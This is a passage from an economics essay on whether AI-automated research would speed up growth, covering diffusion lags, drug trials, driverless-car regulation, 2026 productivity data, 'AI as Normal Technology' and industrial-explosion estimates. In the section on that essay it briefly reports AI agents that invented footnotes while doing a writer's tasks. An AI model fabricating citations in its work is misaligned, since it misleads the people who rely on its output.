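| 10 | 17.9% | 2.8 | 5% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 19.9% | 3.0 | 5% | 25 |

A delay lowers peak growth more when the surge in technology growth is temporary. In the earlier example, where AI multiplies research effort by ten and effort then stays level, technology growth jumps from 1 to 10 percent and then fades. With φ at 10 percent, growth of technology in use peaks at about 3.2 percent, roughly seven years after the jump. The economy eventually gets the whole gain, but its growth never reaches the transformative range.

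Delay also slows the feedback from output to research, because a cheaper battery can help fund another data centre only after people are using it. In the model where growth explodes because λ is 1 and β is 0.8, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by about 15 percent if there is no delay. With a fixed φ, the figure falls to about 7 percent once the frontier is growing much faster than φ. Growth still explodes, but later. AI software faces little of this delay.

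There is little evidence on the size of φ. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that gaps between countries in the use of a typical technology have closed by about 4 percent a year. The gaps have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. If φ were 4 percent and the frontier grew by 20 percent a year, the frontier would be 6 times as advanced as technology in use. But gaps between countries are only a rough guide to the gap between a laboratory and the economy around it.

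### The decision to adopt

Historical adoption lags are long. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average. In an update for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, put the average at 41 years for 31 technologies. The averages conceal a wide range:

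| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The internet and 4G spread quickly, while solar power and electric cars spread slowly, but neither pair is quite a fair guide to how fast AI's inventions would spread. The 4G figure measures how many people live within reach of a network, and phone companies could add the new equipment to masts they already had. The figure for electric cars counts from a General Motors prototype in 1973, and the figure for solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954. Both products were far too expensive for ordinary use at the time, so much of the "adoption lag"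 was a wait for further research, which AI researchers could shorten.

These figures are also averages across rich and poor countries. Fink and colleagues find that advanced economies usually adopted new technologies decades before the world average, so the wait in the country where an invention appears is shorter than the figures in the table.

Uncertainty explains part of the remaining delay. Nelson and Phelps observed that American farmers with more schooling adopted profitable innovations earlier, and argued that these farmers were better at telling promising ideas from bad ones. A farmer who could not judge the technical literature had good reason to wait and see how a neighbour got on. Nelson and Phelps conceded that family background may explain some of the correlation, since prosperous and progressive families were more likely to educate their children.

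This kind of waiting delays growth but doesn't cap it, at least for successive versions of the same product. If ten battery designs appear while a manager is deciding, she can skip nine of them and buy the latest. Many unrelated inventions arriving at once would be different, because each needs its own decision. If a bakery is offered a new oven, a new flour, a new delivery system and a new way of preserving bread in the same month, it will probably consider one or two and ignore the rest.

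The fixed-fraction model may also be too optimistic about the early years. It implies that catch-up is fastest at the start, when the gap is widest, but the share of users who have adopted a technology often follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly. Hybrid corn in the American Midwest is the classic example. Comin and colleagues find that the S-shape disappears once they account for how intensively people use a technology as well as whether they have it, so neither pattern holds everywhere.

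### Reorganising the work

Electric power was an obvious improvement on steam, but factories took decades to benefit from it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that a steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Belts and gears carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shaft, which saved little.

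The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and move production into lighter single-storey buildings. These changes required new factories and new habits among their managers, and owners of a sound steam-powered plant had little reason to tear it down.

Steam still supplied about 80 percent of the power for factory machinery around 1900 (Devine, 1983). Electric motors supplied 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after they were first used in a factory. David and Wright (1999) report in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* that total factor productivity in American manufacturing also grew slowly at first, by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 percent a year in the decade after 1919. David attributed roughly half of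 that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

This looks like a long delay followed by a quick catch-up, which is encouraging for the view that automating research alone could be enough. But one of the most important inventions in history raised TFP growth to only about 5 percent a year, in one sector, for one decade. To grow by 20 percent a year, the whole economy would have to absorb many inventions of that importance at once. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, steam engines, an earlier case, added only 0.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth for 20 years, and then 0.38 points a year for another 20.

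Reorganisation also distorts the statistics. When a firm pays staff to redesign its processes, retrain colleagues and write new software, it is investing, but national accounts miss much of this investment. In the early years, measured productivity falls below true productivity because the statistics count the workers' labour but not all of what they produce. Later, when the investment raises output, measured productivity grows faster than true productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, estimate that counting the hidden investments related to computer hardware and software would raise the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official figure.

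In a 2018 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave a figure of 11.3 percent for the end of 2004, so the gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year over the next 13 years. That is substantial compared with official TFP growth of around 1 percent a year, but too small to account for an unmeasured surge of 10 or 20 percent a year.

Frequent reorganisation disrupts production even when it succeeds. Suppose a factory reorganises whenever the available technology has doubled, and loses a fifth of a year's output each time. At 2 percent annual growth, it reorganises every 35 years and loses about 0.6 percent of its output overall. At 20 percent, it reorganises every three and a half years and loses about 6 percent. Its output is slightly lower than it could have been, but can still grow at 20 percent a year.

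Reorganisation caps the gains from invention if new technology makes each round obsolete before it is finished. A firm that needs ten years to rebuild its factories would always end up with plants designed for technology that was far out of date. It could still benefit by skipping generations of technology, as with batteries, unless workers have to master one generation before they can use the next.

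### From a drug design to a patient

Approval takes longest where a mistake can kill people. The table gives average durations and success rates for drugs in development between 2011 and 2020, taken from a 2021 report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association. The last column is calculated from the success rates.

| Stage | Average duration | Share that moves on | Drugs needed at this stage per approval |
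|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% | 12.7 |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% | 6.6 |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 58% | 1.9 |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | 1.1 |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 7.9% | |

Regulatory review takes only about an eighth of the time a drug spends in trials and review. Even if the regulator decided instantly, a drug would still need more than nine years of trials. In two of the three scenarios where only research and development is automated, people still run those trials.

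One of the first drugs that AI helped discover has taken longer to test than to discover. Insilico Medicine began by searching for a biological target and had a drug candidate for a lung disease about 18 months later, in early 2021. The results of a 12-week trial in 71 patients, published in 2025, were promising, but by then the drug had spent more than four years in testing and still needed a larger trial.

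If AI chose drugs better, fewer would fail in trials. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1 and about 40 percent had passed phase 2. If those rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about 18 percent of drugs entering trials would win approval, more than twice the usual share. However, only about ten drugs had finished phase 2, so the phase 2 rate could easily change.

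Perfect selection of drug candidates would raise the number of approved drugs but would not shorten the wait for any one of them. If trial capacity is scarcest in phase 3, where trials need the most patients and money, the same hospitals could bring 1.9 times as many drugs to approval. If it is scarcest in phase 1, they could bring 12.7 times as many. A tenfold rise in new drugs would therefore probably require several times as many trial patients, doctors and hospitals as today, unless regulators accepted smaller trials.

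Drug approval thus both delays new drugs and limits how many can be tested. The years of testing are the kind of delay that Nelson and Phelps describe in another version of their model, where technology in use equals the frontier of a fixed number of years ago. With a ten-year lag and frontier growth of 20 percent a year, the frontier is 7.4 times as advanced as what patients receive, but medicine in use still improves by 20 percent a year once the first drugs get through. The supply of patients and trial staff limits how many drugs can be tested, and this limit becomes more restrictive as researchers produce more drugs worth testing.

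After a drug is approved, insurers still have to decide whether to pay for it, and doctors have to hear of it and trust it. The first patients in ordinary care then reveal side effects too rare for any trial to catch, which gives regulators a reason to keep control of the drug.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how regulators can take permission back. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

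California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

A good average record was therefore not enough for regulators, who also cared about how the cars behaved in rare situations. Evidence about those situations accumulates slowly. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would have caused about three in the distance Waymo had covered. That is too few to show with confidence that the cars also prevent deaths. Researchers cannot get this evidence just by thinking more, though simulation can help and a bigger fleet would collect it faster.

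Even if self-driving vehicles were approved everywhere immediately, most journeys would not change for years. Americans own nearly 300 million cars and trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take about 18 years even if every new vehicle drove itself. Like the batteries, the fleet would improve with a delay, but by 2050 that delay would probably no longer matter to passengers.

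A driverless taxi service automates production, so it goes beyond automating research alone, but it is a useful test of how regulators treat an invention that works well, though not perfectly. Regulators seem willing to let it spread gradually in places where they can watch it, and to stop it quickly when something unexpected happens.

### Building and installing

The data centre boom is the best recent evidence on how fast people can build something new. It shows that construction can expand within a few years when investors expect large profits. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) estimates that American investment in data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection of $10.3 trillion in investment between 2025 and 2032, which would be larger relative to the economy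 than the railway boom.

But much of the data centre boom displaced other building or relied on foreign factories. Furman assumes that three quarters of the additional data centre investment went on imports. Over the past year, American construction of non-residential buildings other than data centres and power facilities fell by 13 percent after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell by 22 percent. The boom did not cause all of that decline, but a boom in one kind of building can crowd out others by raising interest rates, which makes every project more expensive to finance.

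An economy adopting new technology in every sector at once cannot meet the demand for construction by moving builders from one sector to another. For output to grow by 20 percent a year for long, the stock of machines and buildings has to grow about as fast. With a fixed construction workforce, each worker would have to build 20 percent more every year. Replacing old batteries with better ones delays growth, but the number of battery factories cannot keep doubling every few years unless research also makes builders far more productive. The severity of cost disease also depends on whether research can do this.

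### What the 2026 figures can show

By the end of 2026, AI had produced a series of remarkable research results. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, as one example of AI speeding up research. Over the same period, American productivity grew at an ordinary pace. Output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This matched the average annual growth that Furman had calculated for the period since the end of 2019.

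AI's clearest effect on GDP came from spending. Furman estimates that the data centre boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 percent including the effect of higher share prices. These figures measure extra demand and exclude any productivity gains, the signs of which Furman calls "debatable and not large".

Economists disagree even about those signs. In July, Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD replied that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP had fallen in 2026. Carollo and colleagues also find only small effects so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI.

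One year of productivity data could not settle the matter even if the data were perfect, and they are far from perfect. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Official growth for the last quarter of 2025 was first reported as 2.8 percent (Used Car News, *Productivity Jumped in Q4*) and later revised to 1.8 percent (Used Car News, *Productivity Increased in Q4*). In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also raised its estimate of average growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

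The lags between invention and use matter more than the noise. At the usual pace, a drug designed in 2026 would reach patients around 2037, and Fieldhouse and Mertens found that government research takes 8 to 15 years to clearly raise productivity. In the earlier example of a temporary surge, a tenfold rise in research effort raises the growth rate of technology in use from 1 percent to only about 1.8 percent in the first year. Proofs in pure mathematics may never affect economic output much.

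The 2026 figures therefore provide almost no evidence about whether automated research will eventually transform growth. They do show that it has not done so yet, and they are evidence against the view that discoveries would show up in GDP within months. Earlier signs would come from the steps between discovery and economic growth, such as a sharp rise in the number of drugs entering phase 1 trials or of new materials in pilot production. If those numbers stayed flat for several years while AI kept solving hard research problems, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

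### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most influential argument that these steps will keep AI's effects gradual is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They consider AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity, and expect it to transform the economy over decades because there are limits to how fast people and institutions can change.

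Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages, each with its own limit on speed: the invention of a method, the products that firms build on it, early adoption by individuals, and the adaptation of whole organisations. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of the first stage and AI code editors as an example of the second. He also cites driverless cars, which took decades to get from the first stage to the second. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this would remain true even if AI learned to improve itself.

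They also distrust test scores as a guide to economic effects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that the tasks that are easiest to test tend to be the least like complex professional work. In an example from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), AI matched human experts on a benchmark of realistic work tasks, yet the economic effects remained muted. The essay also describes giving AI agents three of its writer's own tasks. The agents built a web page for an economic model with wrong predictions, wrote an article he would rather have started again, and invented footnotes while copying text between websites.

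Those examples concern AI doing ordinary work, and newer systems may well do better. The argument about deployment applies better to automating research alone. AI systems that replaced office workers could skip some of the reorganisation because they would fit into existing jobs, while a new battery or drug has to go through every stage.

Critics reply that past delays were partly a choice, and Covid-19 vaccines are their best example. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. The average drug takes more than ten times as long. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. By the end of 2021, people around the world had received about 9 billion doses.

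The COVID-19 vaccines show that approval and manufacturing can move much faster when governments make them a priority. But the trials, which had tens of thousands of volunteers, could produce an answer within months because the disease was so common. A trial of a drug that slows dementia has to wait for dementia to progress. The vaccine effort also concentrated money, regulators and hospitals on one disease, while many other trials stopped. It is better evidence that governments can cut delays than that they can do so for hundreds of inventions at once.

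A second reply is that AI itself is spreading quickly. Carollo and colleagues report fast adoption among consumers and firms less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, although most firms still use AI little or not at all. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this reply, noting that in 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, objects to how they use these numbers. It also objects more generally to inferring that AI is like earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually, since they may be gradual only at first.

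That objection is sound, because in the table near the start of this section, use grows gradually in the early years with or without a cap, so a slow start doesn't show whether there is a cap. But the speed at which people took up chatbots is weak evidence of how fast they will adopt batteries, because a chatbot runs on phones and computers that people already own. In the research-alone case, AI needs to spread only to laboratories, but its physical inventions spread only as fast as people can build what is needed.

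Rivalry could speed up adoption. A battery maker that is slow to adopt a better design loses customers to faster competitors, and it loses more by waiting when designs improve more often. Governments have also overridden ordinary procedures when they feared falling behind a rival. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, but they did so by taking workers and materials from civilian production, so the increase does not show that total output could grow that fast. Rivalry also works best on firms' decisions and on reorganisation. A hospital or school with no competitors faces much less of this pressure.

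AI advice might help adoption more widely. If less educated farmers were held back because they found new ideas hard to judge, a manager with an excellent AI adviser has less reason to wait for other firms' results. AI could also plan new factory layouts, draft applications to regulators and check trial data overnight. Furman thinks that firms now struggling to use AI will eventually learn how, and that perhaps a tenth of firms already have. Strictly, such advice goes beyond research, but it would be odd to let AI invent a new battery and not let it explain how to use it.

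In Nelson and Phelps's model, better advice raises φ. If φ doubled from 10 to 20 percent while the frontier grew by 20 percent a year, the frontier would settle at twice the level of technology in use instead of three times, so the level in use would be about 50 percent higher at any given date. Advice that closed the gap entirely would bring a one-time threefold gain, after which the level in use could grow only as fast as the frontier. In a temporary surge, faster adoption would also let more of the surge reach the economy before it faded. Better advice would not help where people already want an invention and know how to use it, but have to wait for a trial to finish or a factory to open.

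## Whether automation could stay confined to research

So far, people have run the trials and built the factories. They might keep those jobs for as long as AI is good at research but bad at most other work. Once AI improves enough to do the jobs, governments or companies might still forbid it to, and people would then keep them until somebody changed the rule or got away with breaking it.

### Which jobs AI would take first

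In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett doubt that there will ever be an AI that can do a researcher's whole job but little else. They argue that replacing a researcher takes much more than reasoning, because the AI would also have to operate complicated software, coordinate with colleagues, keep a project on course for months and handle equipment. An AI that could do all that could also do most of the work of an IT technician, an estate agent or a shop assistant. They therefore expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it takes over research as a whole.

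The argument that automation would spread beyond research is strongest when research includes laboratory work. A robot that can prepare tissue samples and maintain its own instruments could probably learn to assemble batteries too. The argument is weaker for AI that does only cognitive work, because such an AI can be very good at some tasks and poor at others. In 2026, AI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, yet *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) compared watching an AI agent run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

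Economic incentives might also lead AI companies to automate AI research early. The work happens almost entirely on computers. The people who do it earn very high salaries, so replacing them saves money even if the AI is expensive to run. Unlike many medical tasks, writing a training program doesn't legally require a licensed human. Mistakes do less harm than in surgery, since a research team can profit from one brilliant idea among a hundred bad ones. AI companies also know the work firsthand and own detailed records of it, which they can use for training.

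The evidence from 2026 supports an early start. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, concludes that AI already automates a major component of AI research. METR, which Clark cites, estimates that the longest tasks AI completes half the time would take a skilled person about 12 hours, up from about 30 seconds in 2022. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day the company's research staff worked, and that researchers' use of agents was growing faster than other teams' use. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or roughly $150,000 over a working year, which few employers would pay to assist an ordinary office worker.

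However, agent hours measure effort rather than results. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. AI is also already spreading outside research. Friar (2026) reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* that OpenAI's products reach more than a billion users a week and 2.5 million businesses.

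In fields that need laboratories, such as battery and drug research, full automation probably requires capable robots, which would be just as useful in factories. Erdil and Barnett's view of the order in which research and other work will be automated may therefore hold for most research, though not for AI research.

Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, expects AI to automate AI research first and production later. A field reaches "adequacy" when AI could make at least some progress without people, "parity" when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed up progress. Cotra guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots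 and chip factories. Companies would then automate production by using AI in more places and building enough machines for it to control.

A lead of a few years is short compared with the 8 to 15 years that government research takes to clearly raise productivity. If AI automated research five years before it began to automate production, most of what it invented in that time would reach ordinary use after machines had begun to take over production too. Nobody would then observe the long-run growth rates predicted by models in which only research is automated.

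### How a temporary surge could become permanent

AI systems that do research could also invent machines that take over production. Trammell and Korinek point out that machines could in principle do every production task, so faster research would make such machines arrive sooner. A surge in growth that would fade if people kept doing production work could therefore become permanent in practice.

The surge in progress only has to last long enough to produce robots that can do any manual job. In the earlier example of a tenfold jump in research effort that then stays level, the first ten years bring about 45 years' worth of progress at the old pace. If robotics advanced as fast as technology in general, engineers who were 40 years away from such robots at the old pace would build them in about eight years. If they were a century away, they would still need about 68 years, because the surge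 would mostly be over long before then.

Rising wages would encourage automation even if robots did not improve. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which a robot's price in goods stays fixed while wages grow, so firms eventually find even an expensive robot worth buying. Suppose a robot that can do an electrician's whole job costs $500,000 a year to own and run, and an electrician costs $60,000. If wages grow by 2 percent a year, the electrician stays cheaper for about 107 years. If faster research makes wages grow by 10 percent a year, the robot becomes cheaper after about 22 years.

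Cost disease has a similar effect. Robots are manufactured goods, so if they get cheaper along with other manufactured goods, replacing a carer with a robot makes more financial sense every year. Firms gain more from automating human work as it becomes a bigger constraint on the economy.

### Robots that build robots

General-purpose robots could help build more robots. Researchers at Forethought call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion". Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, discusses three phases. AI first directs human workers, for instance by talking an inexperienced builder through each step of wiring a house. Robots and automated factories then reproduce themselves without human labour. In the last phase, machines build things with atomic precision.

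Estimates of how fast automated industry could grow vary enormously. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that take two years to build copies of themselves. If three quarters of the factories do this and the rest make other goods, the stock doubles about every two and a half years. For the eventual peak growth rate, they use the example of fruit flies, which have brains, digestive systems and limbs but can double their total mass in less than a week. The example shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but it is weak evidence about steel mills, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't confidently predict that industry would grow as fast.

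*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast existing industries could grow if robots and computing replaced every worker. It uses official tables of what about 400 American industries bought from one another in 2017. A steel mill, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and a machinery maker needs steel. Binder adds the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. If the industries grew together and reinvested everything they made, their output could double about once a year at most, which is close to what Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought found in 2025.

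Robots would be only a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a $100,000 robot and still get a payback time of less than six months. Growth would depend mainly on how fast factories, machine tools and power plants could reproduce. The table shows how the doubling time changes with the assumptions. The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, in which Binder lets firms adapt their production methods to rapid growth without human workers.

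| Assumption | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| American production methods of 2017, everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, but people consume half of the output | 20 months |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories keep their current hours | Just over 2 years |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
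| Adapted production methods | 4 to 8 months |

The economy could not start doubling at this rate immediately because it now makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal, as Binder explains in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

These estimates assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. They measure physical output rather than GDP, which cost disease would hold back.

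Chips may be the weakest point. One reader objected that cutting-edge chip production is very complex, has long lead times, and might not double every year however much investors spent. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but had not studied the industry in detail. The reply is not fully convincing, because if every robot needs chips, a shortage could limit production even though chips are a small part of the cost.

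### Where research ends and production begins

An industrial explosion involves much more than research, but the boundary between research and other work is sometimes unclear. Under the Frascati Manual's definition, designing a factory that can copy itself and testing the first one would normally count as R&D, but building the hundredth would not. When AI directs human builders, it takes over their management while people still do the physical work.

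Laboratories make it hardest to confine automation to research. If robots could build laboratories and instruments for AI researchers, the shortage of equipment would hold back research much less. But the same robots could build battery factories, so only a rule would keep them out of ordinary production. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to speed up science mainly by doing this kind of supporting work, and less by replacing researchers. If they are right, a strict ban on automated production would slow research too.

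### What a strict rule would give up

In the simple model of research alone, output is A × L, technology times the number of workers, and nobody can manufacture more workers. If machines can do all the producing, output becomes roughly A × K. Here K is the stock of machines, and A is how much a machine produces in a year, which can include more machines. The stock then grows at the rate

s × A − d

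where s is the share of output that people reinvest and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $50 of output a year, people reinvest 40 percent of it, and 5 percent of the machines wear out. The economy grows by 15 percent a year without any new technology. If A also improves by 1 percent a year, growth reaches about 21 percent after 25 years and keeps rising.

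Returns on investment do not fall, because a bakery can add a robot baker with every new oven. The growth rate still depends on how productive the machines are. If $100 worth of machines produced only $33 a year, growth would start at about 8 percent.

Scarce land and minerals would slow this growth, though perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent. With a share of exactly 5 percent, automated production would eventually grow 20 times as fast as TFP. The table compares the cases for an r of 1/3 and population growth of 1 percent. It shows eventual growth in output per person, after any temporary surge has passed:

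| What machines do | No limit from resources | Resources earn 5% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Neither research nor production | 0.56% | 0.5% |
| Research only | 1.25% | 1.1% |
| Production only | Keeps rising | 5.7% |
| Both | Explosive | Explosive |

Automating production alone brings about five times as much long-run growth as automating research alone, even with the resource limit. The 5.7 percent growth rate would be higher if human research didn't slow as population growth became the only source of new researchers. If total factor productivity grew by 1 percent a year, total output would grow by 20 percent.

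When machines do both research and production, the r needed for explosive growth falls from 0.6 to about 0.05, because the additional output pays for more machines in factories as well as laboratories. Even the lowest estimate for corn, 0.16, is above that threshold. Trammell and Korinek add that resources may eventually become a tighter limit, which could slow growth, but only after a substantial period of acceleration.

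A rule that reserved only a few jobs for people would limit growth much less than a ban on all automated production. Binder argues that if one task in 20 were reserved for people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people displaced from other tasks could move to the reserved ones. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years.

RAND, an American research organisation, estimated a smaller effect from a different rule, under which AI can only assist people. Its researchers simulated this "Tool World" and an "Agent World", where AI can replace people completely. Annual GDP growth was higher in Agent World by 3.8 percentage points on average, and by 2.6 points in the median simulation. RAND presents these results as an upper bound because they assume that advanced AI is safe and works as intended. Tool World lets AI assist with ordinary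 work but does not let it run research on its own, so the results do not directly estimate how much growth would be lost by confining AI to research.

The strongest reasons for a strict rule confining automation to research concern workers' income and political power more than growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone would probably leave workers with a lasting share of income, whereas automating production would in most cases push that share towards zero, though total wages could still rise if output grew fast enough. Binder worries that governments will have less reason to listen to their citizens if they no longer need them as taxpayers or soldiers.

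### Whether a rule could hold

An employer who broke a ban on robots could recover the price of one within weeks or months, and a country that lifted the ban could attract factories from other countries. Binder expects a ban in one American state to move construction to neighboring states, and a ban across the United States to leave China with a far larger industrial base. If both countries agreed to a ban, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder and Moorhouse discuss why competition makes such restraint unstable.

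Countries do keep rules that slow their growth, such as limits on house building. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think very fast growth in one country would be much harder for others to ignore than the effect of a policy that adds a percentage point or so. If even a few countries allowed wider automation, it would not stay confined to research.

Enforcement might be easier than this suggests, at least at first. Automated factories are large, use a lot of electricity and need advanced chips that few companies can make. Governments can also act quickly against AI companies. The United States temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release. A ban could plausibly delay automated production by some years, but it would become harder to maintain as rising wages made robots more profitable.

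A strict rule would also take away much of the money that now funds AI research. Friar explains that OpenAI uses revenue from its growing customer base to fund further research and computing. Companies that could sell AI only for research would lose most of those customers, and the remaining buyers would capture only part of the value of their discoveries. Governments would probably have to pay for much of the research.

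On the other hand, a rule confining automation to research would free computing power for that research. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model, and the computing used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59 percent the following week. Researchers made up for about 85 percent of the drop by moving work to other models. That shift was between research projects within one company, and moving all the chips that now serve customers would take longer.

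### What research is worth to governments

Governments may want automated research even where it does little for GDP. A better chip, a new way to break into a rival's networks or a missile that existing defences cannot stop could change the balance of power. A government could automate research in those fields and leave the rest of the economy to people, which would give its rivals good reason to worry but hardly change growth.

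Automating research alone is most useful to a government when the weapon is software, because anyone who has the software can copy it without building a factory and needs only enough chips to run it. OpenAI, for example, tightened security for Astra because preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

Most other weapons require factories. Binder argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power. A government that automated weapons research because it feared a rival would have the same reason to automate its weapons factories. Robots that can build drones can also build batteries and houses.
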